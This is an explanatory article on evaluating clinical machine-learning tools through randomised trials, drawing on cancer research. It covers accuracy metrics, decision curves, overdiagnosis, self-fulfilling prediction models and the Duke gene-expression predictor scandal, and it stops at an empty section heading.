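# Clinical trials of machine-learning tools in medicine, and what cancer research can teach them

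## What is being tested, and why look to cancer research?

A clinical machine-learning tool is software that turns information about a patient into a prediction, a classification or advice. It relies on a model, an algorithm that has learned patterns from many past cases instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Developers mostly judge these models by running them on stored cases with known answers and counting how many they get right. A clinical trial instead tests whether patients do better when their doctors use the tool. Drug companies have had to test their products this way for decades, and several authors now want the makers of medical software to do the same, using methods that cancer researchers have done much to refine.

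A machine-learning tool is a model plus the screen, alert or workflow through which the model's output reaches clinicians. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) draw a similar distinction in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*. They write that computational experiments are enough to assess a model, but that the effects of software that "informs or influences clinical or administrative decisions" depend on what its users perceive, understand and then do.

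Breast screening is a well-studied example. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose main result appeared in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), used software to score each examination from 1 to 10 and to help radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or less and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026).

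A score for the risk of emergency admission uses patient records instead of images. Each month, a general practice might use age, past hospital stays and prescriptions to estimate the chance that each patient on its list will have an emergency admission within a year. A nurse then phones the patients at highest risk. The tool includes the nurse's routine for using the risk estimates as well as the model that produces them.

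A third kind of tool is a large language model that suggests possible diagnoses and a plan after a doctor types in a patient's history and symptoms. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) separates this open-ended reasoning from perceptual tasks, such as finding a lesion in an image, and finds the strongest evidence of benefit for perceptual tasks, in breast screening and colonoscopy. Open-ended advice is also harder to score, since two good doctors may write different plans for the same patient.

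### Measuring accuracy

The admission score is the easiest way to see what the usual accuracy figures mean. As an invented example, suppose a practice scores 1,000 patients, and 100 of them are admitted to hospital as emergencies over the next year.

| Group | Patients | Risk the model predicted | Admitted | Not admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Middle | 200 | 13% | 26 | 174 |
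| Low | 700 | 2% | 14 | 686 |
| All | 1,000 | | 100 | 900 |

Suppose the nurse telephones only the high group. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 60 of the 100 patients who became emergencies, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 860 of 900, or 95.6%. If the nurse also telephones the middle group, sensitivity rises to 86% and specificity falls to 76.2%, and 214 of the 300 calls go to people who would have stayed out of hospital anyway. The model is the same in both cases and only the cut-off differs. Where to put the cut-off depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a wasted call.

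High specificity can still mean many false alarms when the condition is rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the false-positive rate at MASAI's interim analysis was 1.5% in both groups. That is 15 women per 1,000, compared with 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 with the software's help. The percentage of correct answers is also a poor guide when the condition is rare. A model that flagged nobody in the table would be correct for 900 patients in 1,000 but would miss all 100 who have the condition.

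The area under the curve (AUC) sums up performance over every possible cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves. The area beneath it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen non-admitted one, with ties counting half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one admitted and one non-admitted patient. The admitted patient scores higher in 69,436 of them and ties in 16,528, so the AUC is (69,436 + 8,264) / 90,000, or about 0.86. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. For comparison, a commercial mammogram model reached 0.928 in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

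The AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. The model in the table is well calibrated. For example, it gave 700 people a risk of 2%, and 14 of them (2%) went to hospital. A second model that put the same people in the same groups but halved every risk, to 30%, 6.5% and 1%, would have the same AUC, yet it would predict 50 admissions where 100 occurred. A practice that hired nurses based on that forecast would hire too few. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), does reflect this error. It is 0.060 for the first model and 0.070 for the second, and lower is better. Yadav and Gupta (2026), in *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, warn that relying on the AUC alone can hide poor calibration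 and harmful trade-offs at the chosen cut-off, such as too many missed cancers.

### What a randomised trial adds

None of these figures shows whether the nurse's calls kept anybody out of hospital. To find out, researchers have to compare patients whose care involved the tool with patients whose care did not. Simply comparing practices that have adopted the software with those that have not can mislead, because early adopters may also be better staffed or have richer patients. The US National Cancer Institute's *How Do Clinical Trials Work?* describes the same problem with drugs. If doctors could choose who got a new treatment, they might put healthier patients in that group without meaning to, which would make the treatment look better than it is.

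In a randomised trial, chance rather than choice, usually in the form of a computer program, assigns each patient to the intervention arm, which receives the new treatment or tool, or to the control arm, which receives standard care. Genin and Grote (2021) explain in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* that random assignment makes baseline prognostic factors (age, disease severity and anything else at the start that affects how a patient will do) independent of the arm. If 30% of the patients are frail, on average 30% of each arm will be frail, because the assignment has no connection with frailty. The same holds for causes of illness that nobody thought to record, so statistical adjustment afterwards cannot fully replace randomisation.

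Randomisation balances the arms only on average. It removes systematic differences between them but leaves chance ones, which shrink as the trial grows. With 50 patients in each arm, the share of frail patients in the two arms will typically differ by about 9 percentage points; with 1,000 in each, by about 2. Bias can also enter after randomisation, because clinicians may behave differently once they know which arm a patient is in. Most of Genin and Grote's paper is about this problem.

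Before the trial starts, the researchers choose an endpoint, the outcome they will compare between the arms. The best endpoints record how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live, but these can take years to show a difference. A surrogate endpoint stands in for them. It "is expected to predict" the benefit rather than measure it directly, according to the US government definition reproduced in ACRP's *Surrogate Endpoint*. Some surrogates are much more trustworthy than others. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* reserves the word "validated" for those with a clear mechanistic rationale and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit.

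Machine-learning trials rely heavily on surrogate endpoints. In a randomised colonoscopy trial that Yadav and Gupta include in their review, the software helped doctors find more lesions, but the researchers did not measure deaths from cancer. MASAI used a better endpoint, interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Finding more harmless tumours does not reduce the number of interval cancers, but that number is still a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer.

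The MASAI researchers randomised 105,934 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the software arm against 1.76 in the control arm, a ratio of 0.88. That is roughly 82 women against 93, so a few more or fewer cases by chance would have changed the ratio noticeably. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Because this range includes 1, which would mean no difference between the arms, the trial did not establish that the software prevents interval cancers.

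Because much of the software's appeal is that it saves radiologists' time, the MASAI trial only had to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new approach is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so the whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates had to lie below 1.20. Its upper end was 1.18, so the trial narrowly passed. Had the upper end been 1.25, the trial would have failed with the same ratio of 0.88. The margin is a judgement about how much extra risk women should be asked to accept. At the control arm's rate, 20% is about one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened, and a reader who thinks that is too many need not accept the word "non-inferior".

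A trial's arms, endpoint and margin can still leave it unclear which treatment effect the researchers want to estimate. The estimand specifies that effect. ICH, the international body that harmonises the rules for drug testing, defines it as a precise description of the treatment effect that answers the trial's clinical question. It describes what would happen to the same patients under each of the treatments compared. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists five components, including the population, the treatments, the endpoint and the summary measure. For MASAI, these four would be women in the Swedish screening programme, software-supported reading compared with standard double reading, interval cancer, and the ratio of the two interval cancer rates.

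The fifth component concerns intercurrent events, which happen after assignment and complicate the comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) version of the guideline gives the example of patients who stop their assigned treatment. The typical case with software is a doctor who never opens the alert. Researchers who include that doctor's patients are estimating the effect of supplying the tool. If they exclude those patients to estimate the effect of using it, they lose some of the protection of randomisation, because doctors who open alerts may differ from those who do not.

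### Why cancer research?

Cancer drugs are often toxic at doses close to those that work, so researchers test them in stages and expose more people only when the previous stage's results justify it. In phase 1, they give the drug to 15 to 30 people, by the National Cancer Institute's count, to find a safe dose. Cancer Research UK's *Phases of clinical trials* explains that the first few patients get very little and the next few slightly more, and that most have already had every other available treatment. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to 50 to 100 people and look for signs that it works, such as shrinking tumours. Phase 3 trials are usually randomised and compare the drug with the current standard treatment in a hundred to several thousand patients. Regulators rely on these results, along with those of the earlier phases, when they decide whether to approve the drug. In phase 4, researchers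 monitor the drug once it is on sale, when rarer side effects and long-term harms can appear.

A second reason to look to oncology, and perhaps the more important one for software, is that cancer specialists have had to evaluate tests that are themselves algorithms for two decades. A gene-expression test measures the activity of many genes in a tumour and combines the measurements into one score, for example for the risk that a breast cancer will return. The FDA announced draft guidance on such tests in 2006. A further draft, the FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Multivariate Index Assays* (2007), defined them partly as tests whose result has a "non-transparent" derivation that the doctor who receives it cannot work out or verify independently. The definition excluded well-known public formulas such as the Framingham score for heart disease, because doctors could use and interpret them with knowledge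 they already had.

The FDA's nonbinding draft also tied the burden of proof to a test's intended use. A device that indicated the risk of recurrence might fall into the agency's middle risk class, but the same device, with the same mathematics, might need the most demanding form of review if its maker intended it to predict who should receive chemotherapy. Similarly, a mammogram model might need stronger evidence if it sends women home without a radiologist's opinion than if it only sets the order in which a radiologist reads the scans.

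Several writers have proposed testing machine-learning tools as medicine tests drugs. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, credit the philosopher Alex John London with proposing this first. He argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on rigorous testing for drugs whose mechanism is uncertain, and could do the same for opaque models. In 2020 Park and colleagues, all IBM employees, set out phases for evaluating medical software alongside those for drugs and devices. In 2021 Genin and Grote supported the call for randomised trials but argued that the designs used for drugs need rethinking when the intervention is advice to a doctor. These proposals concern medicine in general, but cancer research is the closest precedent because staged drug trials and the testing of opaque algorithms developed there side by side.

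A precedent can mislead. Ratti and Zuchowski say that the parallel "has not gone beyond the level of a fascinating suggestion", and that the success of randomised trials with drugs makes it likely, without proving it, that something similar will work for models. Drugs and machine-learning tools differ in at least one way, because a drug acts on the body once the patient has taken it, whereas a tool does nothing for a patient until somebody acts on its output.

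Anyone deciding whether to adopt such a tool needs to know three things. Does it have clinical utility, meaning that patients are better off with it than without it? Will it also help in hospitals and for patients that the trial did not include? If the trial went well, does it matter that the model is opaque, meaning that nobody can follow how it gets from input to output?

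## Why can an accurate model fail to help patients, or even harm them?

A model's output helps a patient only if somebody sees it, believes it and acts differently because of it, and the changed treatment works better than the one the patient would otherwise have had. Accuracy studies measure none of these steps. In *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012) traced the steps through a large set of randomised trials of medical tests and cautioned against treating accuracy as a surrogate for patients' health.

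Only some patients get through each step between a model's output and a better outcome, and these fractions multiply. Suppose a model gives doctors new information about 30% of patients and only confirms their opinion of the rest. Doctors act on half of the new outputs, and the treatment they choose helps one in five of the patients who get it. The share of patients who benefit is 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3%. A better model that gave new information about 36% of patients would raise this to 3.6%. Persuading doctors to act on 80% of the new outputs from the original model would raise it to 4.8%, though that is probably optimistic, since some of the outputs that doctors ignore are wrong.

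The same multiplication makes trials of tests very large. A trial that randomised the treatment among patients whose doctors would act on the output would need to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a trial that randomised all patients to care with or without the model. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so the trial of the model would need about 44 times as many.

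### Losses along the chain

PRISM, a model in Wales, is a real counterpart to the emergency-admission score in the earlier example. It uses 37 variables, mostly from patients' records. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that introduced PRISM to 32 general practices in random order and compared the periods with and without it for 230,099 patients. The model's AUC was 0.749, about as good as other scores of its kind. Yet once practices had the software, emergency admissions rose by 1% and the yearly cost of care rose by £76 per patient.

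Staff hardly used the tool. Across all 32 practices, 58 people registered and logged in 260 times, about eight times per practice. Most practices printed a list of patients, mainly to qualify for payments for reviewing people at high risk. The researchers had not specified what practices should do for the people on the list, and a plan to give practices more help from community teams fell through. Snooks and colleagues suspect that the lists made doctors more aware of unmet needs and more willing to send patients to hospital.

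The lack of evidence for benefit is clearer than the evidence of harm. A payment scheme required practices to start reviewing high-risk patients when the software arrived, so the trial tested the software and the scheme together. The evidence of harm also depends on the statistical method, because admissions in the two highest-risk groups rose when the researchers analysed the logarithm of the rates but fell slightly when they analysed the rates themselves.

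Doctors may also not trust a result enough to act on it. In a lung cancer trial that Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe, PET scans identified patients whose cancer had spread too far for surgery to cure. But the surgeons preferred to confirm this with their standard operative staging, and the scans did not reduce the proportion of patients who had their chests opened. In another trial, a rapid genetic test could help tell viral from bacterial chest infections, but doctors waited for the slower bacterial results, so patients did not get treatment any sooner.

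A chatbot that is accurate when tested alone can still fail when patients use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asking them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the whole scenario. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, often because people left out symptoms. These participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, and did worse than a control group who mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and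 people were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones. Newer models may ask better questions, but a test on complete scenarios would not show whether they do.

Even when a tool changes doctors' decisions, patients' health may not improve. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies of computer alerts that warn doctors of a sudden loss of kidney function. With alerts, doctors consulted kidney specialists more often, started dialysis more often and gave fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. Kidney injury worsened in fewer patients, but mortality did not fall. These alerts generally apply simple rules to blood results rather than machine learning, but a machine-learning alert also depends on doctors to act on it.

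A trial in Taiwan, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a machine-learning tool that looked for signs of a weakly pumping heart in the heart tracings of 13,631 hospital patients. Doctors who saw its results newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of their patients, compared with 1.1% in the control arm. The researchers did not design the trial to show whether the extra patients diagnosed lived longer or stayed out of hospital. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, argue that a change in what doctors do is only a surrogate for patients' health, and is trustworthy if the test is more accurate than the old one and the new treatment helps the patients it newly reaches. Even a test that is right 99% of the time may do nothing for patients if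 no effective treatment exists.

A test can affect patients through more than its accuracy. Patients with ventilator-associated pneumonia had fewer days of fever when a faster laboratory test showed 2.8 days sooner which antibiotics would work. In another trial that Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues cite, people with back pain who had an X-ray reported more pain and poorer health than people who only saw a doctor, perhaps because the X-ray showed harmless abnormalities that worried them.

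### Weighing hits against false alarms

Even if doctors always follow the model, whether patients benefit depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Sensitivity and specificity don't account for this. Decision curve analysis, introduced in 2006, includes the comparison through the threshold probability p, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose treatment.

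Let p be the chance that a person has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1−p) × H, so the threshold for treatment is the value of p at which p/(1−p) = H/B. Someone whose threshold is 10% therefore regards one unnecessary treatment as a ninth as bad as one missed case. *Decision curve analysis revisited* sets out this reasoning and notes that the threshold is subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

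Net benefit uses this exchange rate to convert false alarms into the same unit as true cases:

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1−p)

Here TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, it flags 90 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.09 − 0.09 × 1/9 = 0.08, which is as good as finding 80 of the ill patients with no false alarms. At a threshold of 50%, a false alarm is as bad as a missed case, and the net benefit is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0.

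| Threshold p | False alarms that cancel out one true case | Net benefit of following the model | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.089 | 0.091 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | −0.800 |
| 75% | 1/3 | −0.180 | −2.600 |

Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero, so the model is the best of the three policies only for thresholds between about 1.2% and 50%, even though its accuracy is the same in every row. Treating everybody is better if the treatment is a cheap and harmless pill, and treating nobody is better if it is a dangerous operation.

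In this example the model gives only a yes or a no. When a model gives a risk, the cut-off moves with the threshold, so the counts of true and false positives change too. A decision curve plots the net benefit over the range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two models for predicting prostate cancer in men with a raised result on the PSA blood test. One had an AUC of 0.67 but poor calibration, and the other had an AUC of 0.61. A doctor could not tell from those figures which to use. The decision curve showed that neither model was better than offering every such man a biopsy unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would require a risk that high before agreeing to a biopsy.

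Vickers and colleagues also argue against demanding statistical significance for net benefit. In their invented study of 600 men, a model would spare 9 men in every 100 a biopsy at the 10% threshold, although the confidence interval for its advantage just included zero. They say a doctor has to decide about the next patient anyway, and so should choose the option with the higher expected value and let the uncertainty guide further research. This is sound advice for choosing between policies when net benefit captures everything that matters, which it often doesn't.

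The formula assumes that every flagged patient is treated, but the surgeons in the PET trial did not act on what they saw. It credits the model with cases that doctors would have found without it, unless the analyst also calculates the net benefit of the doctors' own judgement. The benefit of treatment enters the formula only through p, so overestimating that benefit makes the model look better than it is. The basic version also omits the cost and discomfort of the test. A decision curve is still an easy way to rule models out, because a model that does worse than treating everyone or nobody at every sensible threshold is hardly worth a trial.

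### Finding disease that would have done no harm

Net benefit also counts every detected case as a gain. This is a mistake in cases of overdiagnosis, the detection of a disease that would never have harmed the person if nobody had found it. Further tests can usually correct a false positive, but an overdiagnosed cancer looks like any other cancer under the microscope, so researchers record it as a true positive. A model that finds more such cancers will have higher sensitivity and net benefit.

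Doctors cannot tell at diagnosis which cancers are harmless. According to *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, doctors therefore manage all the cancers that screening finds in the same way, and overdiagnosed people go through surgery, radiotherapy or years of anxious monitoring without benefit.

Estimates of how common this is vary widely. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives about 10% to more than 50% for breast cancer, depending on the method, and *The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians* gives 18% to 25% in lung screening studies. For thyroid cancer in well-resourced regions, *Beyond Overdiagnosis* cites an estimate of almost half of cases in men and more than 80% in women.

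An invented screening programme shows how overdiagnosis can mislead. It finds 50 cancers among 10,000 people, and 10 of those patients die of their cancer within ten years. The programme then buys software that finds 60 cancers, but the extra 10 would never have caused symptoms. Detection rises by 20%, and ten-year survival among the diagnosed rises from 80% (40 of 50) to 83% (50 of 60). The same 10 people still die, and 10 others have treatment they did not need.

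Real software probably finds a mixture of harmless and dangerous disease, which also matters for treatment. Staub and colleagues point out that the extra cases a more sensitive test finds are likely to differ from those that older tests found, and researchers tested the treatments on the older group. For example, magnetic resonance imaging finds spots of breast cancer that ordinary imaging misses. Surgeons often remove more tissue as a result, but it is uncertain whether these women do better. Colonoscopy software raises a similar doubt, because most of the extra polyps it finds are not advanced. A randomised comparison with long follow-up can help settle these questions, since detecting dangerous cancers earlier should lead to fewer advanced cancers and deaths later.

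### Forecasts that make themselves come true

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) opens with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise using it less. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best forecasts. But fast-growing tumours, which have the worse forecasts, respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

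The numbers in this example are invented. The centre has 500 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% of whom survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 500 have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without. Trained on the old records, the model correctly predicts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second. The centre then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

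| | Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | After: only slow-growing tumours do |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Survivors, fast-growing | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| All survivors | 500 | 400 |
| Sensitivity (survivors with the good forecast) | 60% | 75% |
| Specificity (deaths with the poor forecast) | 60% | 67% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

For a model with only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The new policy causes 100 more deaths within six months, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. This happens because the policy widens the gap in survival between the two groups, which makes survivors easier to tell from patients who die.

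The general result holds only under strict conditions. Patients fall into two groups, and they either get the treatment or do not. Before deployment, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never lowers the chance of the outcome in either group, and the outcome is neither certain nor impossible, then the AUC cannot fall after deployment. When the outcome is survival, any treatment that helps some patients and harms none meets the condition on treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model whose AUC does not fall after deployment self-fulfilling. The model is also harmful if the new policy takes an effective treatment away from one of the groups.

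A rise in AUC doesn't by itself show whether patients are better or worse off. If the centre had treated nobody before, and then used the model to start treating the patients with good forecasts, any rise in AUC would mean that those patients were now living longer. The AUC can also fall when patients benefit. Suppose a model identifies 500 people with a 20% risk of a heart attack and 500 with a 5% risk, and doctors give the high-risk group a preventive drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 125 to 75, and the AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.59. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was preventing 50 heart attacks.

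This result doesn't depend on how well the model performed on historical data, so testing it on other hospitals' old records would give no protection. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between groups. In some cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

More surprisingly, they also show that a model has not helped if it is well calibrated on the historical data and stays well calibrated after doctors start using it to decide on treatment. Predictions that were right under the old treatment stay right only if the outcome remains just as common in each group, so either that group's treatment has not changed or the change made no difference. In the heart attack example, the 20% forecast was wrong because the drug worked.

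The proof covers only the simplest case, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more realistic ones to future work. Doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and real models use many variables, so patients with the same score can differ widely. A new policy could help some of them and harm others while the average outcome stayed the same. The theorems show that harm and good accuracy can occur together, but they don't estimate how often this happens.

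These conditions do exist in practice, however. Doctors use the Manchester score in small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. In intensive care, *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a forecast of poor survival could exclude stem-cell transplant patients from ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and so worsen their survival. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support because of a poor forecast. The patient dies whether the forecast was right or wrong, so the doctors cannot learn from that death whether to trust the next forecast.

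### What this means for monitoring

Hospitals and regulators often plan to check a model's accuracy after deployment and update the model if accuracy drops. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that guidance from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency mostly concerns predictive performance. In the radiotherapy example, checking the AUC would not reveal a problem, but checking calibration would, because only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive instead of the predicted 40%. If the centre then retrains the model on its new records, the predicted survival for this group drops to 20%. The model is well calibrated again, its AUC is still 0.71, and the case for withholding radiotherapy now looks stronger.

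To detect the harm, the centre would have to record who received radiotherapy and how long they lived, as well as the model's predictions. Comparing survival before and after deployment would help, but other changes in care over the same period could hide or mimic the model's effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients with those of the other caregivers. In the example, caregivers without the model would continue to treat fast-growing tumours. At six months, 500 of every 1,000 of their patients would be alive, compared with 400 of every 1,000 patients whose caregivers had the model.

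## What did cancer research learn from testing gene-expression predictors?

Cancer researchers faced many of the same problems in the 2000s, when they began to test gene-expression predictors. These predictors apply a trained formula to the activity of dozens of genes, picked from thousands, to forecast, for example, whether a drug will shrink a tumour. Usually nobody can explain why those particular genes should matter. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) ("omics" means the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules) contrasts these predictors with tests for a single substance, such as HER2 in breast cancer, whose role in the disease doctors understand. When a test can't be checked against known biology, it matters more how well people check the data and the formula.

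That job is hard because a study typically measures far more genes than it has samples. One predictor from Duke University came from 15 samples of cancer cells, nine resistant to the drug and six sensitive. If none of 12,500 gene readings had anything to do with the drug, each would still have a 2 in 5,005 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so about five would do so by luck. A model built from those five would have an AUC of 1 on the 15 samples and about 0.5 on new ones. Fitting chance patterns in the training data in this way is called overfitting.

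### The Duke predictors

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke published a method for predicting which chemotherapy would work for a patient. They used the NCI-60, a panel of 60 human cancer cell lines with public data on how each line responds to various drugs. For each drug they picked the most sensitive and the most resistant lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between them, and trained a model on those genes. They applied the model to gene-activity measurements from patients' tumours and reported that it predicted who would respond. A follow-up paper in 2007 suggested that choosing drugs this way could raise the response rate in a group of breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%.

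Duke soon began to use the predictors in trials. The Institute of Medicine committee examined three that opened in 2007 and 2008.

| Patients | Drugs the predictors helped choose between | Planned | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early breast cancer, before surgery | Doxorubicin or docetaxel | 270 | 56 |
| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin or pemetrexed, each with gemcitabine | 80 | 47 |
| Early lung cancer | Vinorelbine or pemetrexed, each with cisplatin | 117 | 24 |

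The cisplatin predictor was used in a lung cancer trial although the researchers had validated it only on ovarian cancer cells and ovarian tumours. In March 2008, Potti wrote in a grant application that it was "probably a little bit premature" to use the pemetrexed predictor to sort patients, but the trial that did so had opened five months earlier.

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, had looked into the method because colleagues there wanted to use it. They could not reproduce the results, and the published descriptions were not detailed enough to show why, so they worked backwards from the figures and posted data to infer what the Duke group had done. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) reported a series of simple mistakes.

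The most dangerous error was a swap of labels. In the posted training data for doxorubicin, the sensitive cell lines were labeled "resistant" and the resistant ones "sensitive". One of the lines labeled sensitive was NCI/ADR-RES, whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant" (Adriamycin is a brand name for doxorubicin). For every drug that Baggerly and Coombes could check in more than one source, the labels had flipped at least once. A model trained on swapped labels recommends the drug to the patients it is least likely to help. The AUC may not reveal this, because it doesn't change if the test labels are swapped too.

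Another mistake shifted the published gene lists by one row, so they named the neighbours of the genes the model had used. For cisplatin, undoing the shift recovered 41 of the 45 entries. The Duke researchers had singled out the other four as biologically plausible because they help cells repair DNA. This apparent mechanism made the faulty predictor more convincing, even though two of the four genes were not on the type of chip that supplied the data.

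The doxorubicin test set also had errors. Only 84 of its 122 samples were distinct, and some were labeled both sensitive and resistant. For the best-performing drug in the 2007 breast cancer study, the published predictions had an AUC of 0.943. Baggerly and Coombes rebuilt that predictor as closely as they could and got 0.348, which is worse than guessing. When they applied the Duke method to the NCI-60 lines without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

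Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, after the National Cancer Institute (NCI) had raised its own concerns, and asked two outside statisticians to review the predictors. During the review, Baggerly sent Duke officials evidence that a newly posted validation set had wrong labels throughout. The university's leaders did not give the evidence to the reviewers because they feared it would bias them. The reviewers judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed", although they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the findings. The trials restarted in February 2010.

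NCI staff then obtained the data and code for the cisplatin predictor and could not reproduce its results either. The trials stopped again in July, and Duke's check against the original records found corrupted data in several validation sets. One set covered 133 breast cancer patients, of whom 34 had responded to treatment and 99 had not. Those totals matched the source, but 24 patients were mislabeled, 12 responders as non-responders and 12 non-responders as responders. The predictor seemed to work with these errors but not after they were corrected.

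Duke ended the trials between November 2010 and February 2011, and by January 2012 journals had retracted five of the group's papers. Many of the usual safeguards had failed. The journals had published the work, and Duke's cancer protocol committee had apparently relied on their judgement. Duke later contacted 162 of Potti's co-authors on 40 papers, and none had asked for a retraction before the university did.

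### Locking the test before validating it

At the NCI's request, an Institute of Medicine committee worked out how such tests should move from the laboratory to a clinical trial. Its process has two stages. The first stage starts with a discovery phase, in which researchers build the model, write down the complete computational procedure and lock it so that it no longer changes. They then confirm the locked procedure on samples that were not used to build it, preferably without knowing the patients' outcomes. In the validation phase, a certified clinical laboratory turns the procedure into a working test and checks that it performs reliably. The second stage starts only after that, and uses a trial or a study of stored samples to assess whether patients benefit.

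The committee drew what it called a "bright line" between the two stages. Researchers have to validate and lock the whole test, from sample handling to calculation, before crossing it. If they change the test afterwards, they have to return to the validation phase and get fresh approval from the ethics board.

Locking a model means fixing its cut-off as well as its formula. A cut-off that researchers choose after seeing the outcomes will fit chance patterns in those patients' data, just as an overfitted formula does. In the Duke papers, the researchers used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours, so the two validation studies cannot have tested a single locked model.

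The NCI turned these principles into a checklist for the trials it funds. *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials* (McShane, Cavenagh and colleagues, 2013) lists 30 criteria, from the storage of specimens to regulatory approval. Lisa McShane, the first author, was the NCI statistician who had investigated the Duke predictors, and some of the criteria seem to respond to that case. Under one, investigators should search journal correspondence and retraction notices for doubts about a predictor and make sure they have been resolved.

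Another criterion is that the procedure must work on one patient at a time. Many laboratories adjusted each gene reading by subtracting the average of all the samples they processed together. A reading of 8 becomes +2 in a batch whose average is 6 and −1 in a batch whose average is 9, so a patient's result could depend on who else was tested that day. Some algorithms also involve random steps. McShane and colleagues consider a model unsuitable for clinical predictions if the same measurements give noticeably different answers on different runs and nobody can control the variation.

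Validation can also go wrong without any obvious cheating. Researchers often search all their patients' data for the most promising genes before dividing the patients into training and test sets. Because the test patients' data helped to choose the genes, the estimated accuracy can be almost as inflated as if the researchers had tested the model on its own training data. McShane and colleagues found such flaws in many papers in reputable journals, and warn against treating publication as proof that a predictor works.

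### Three separate hurdles

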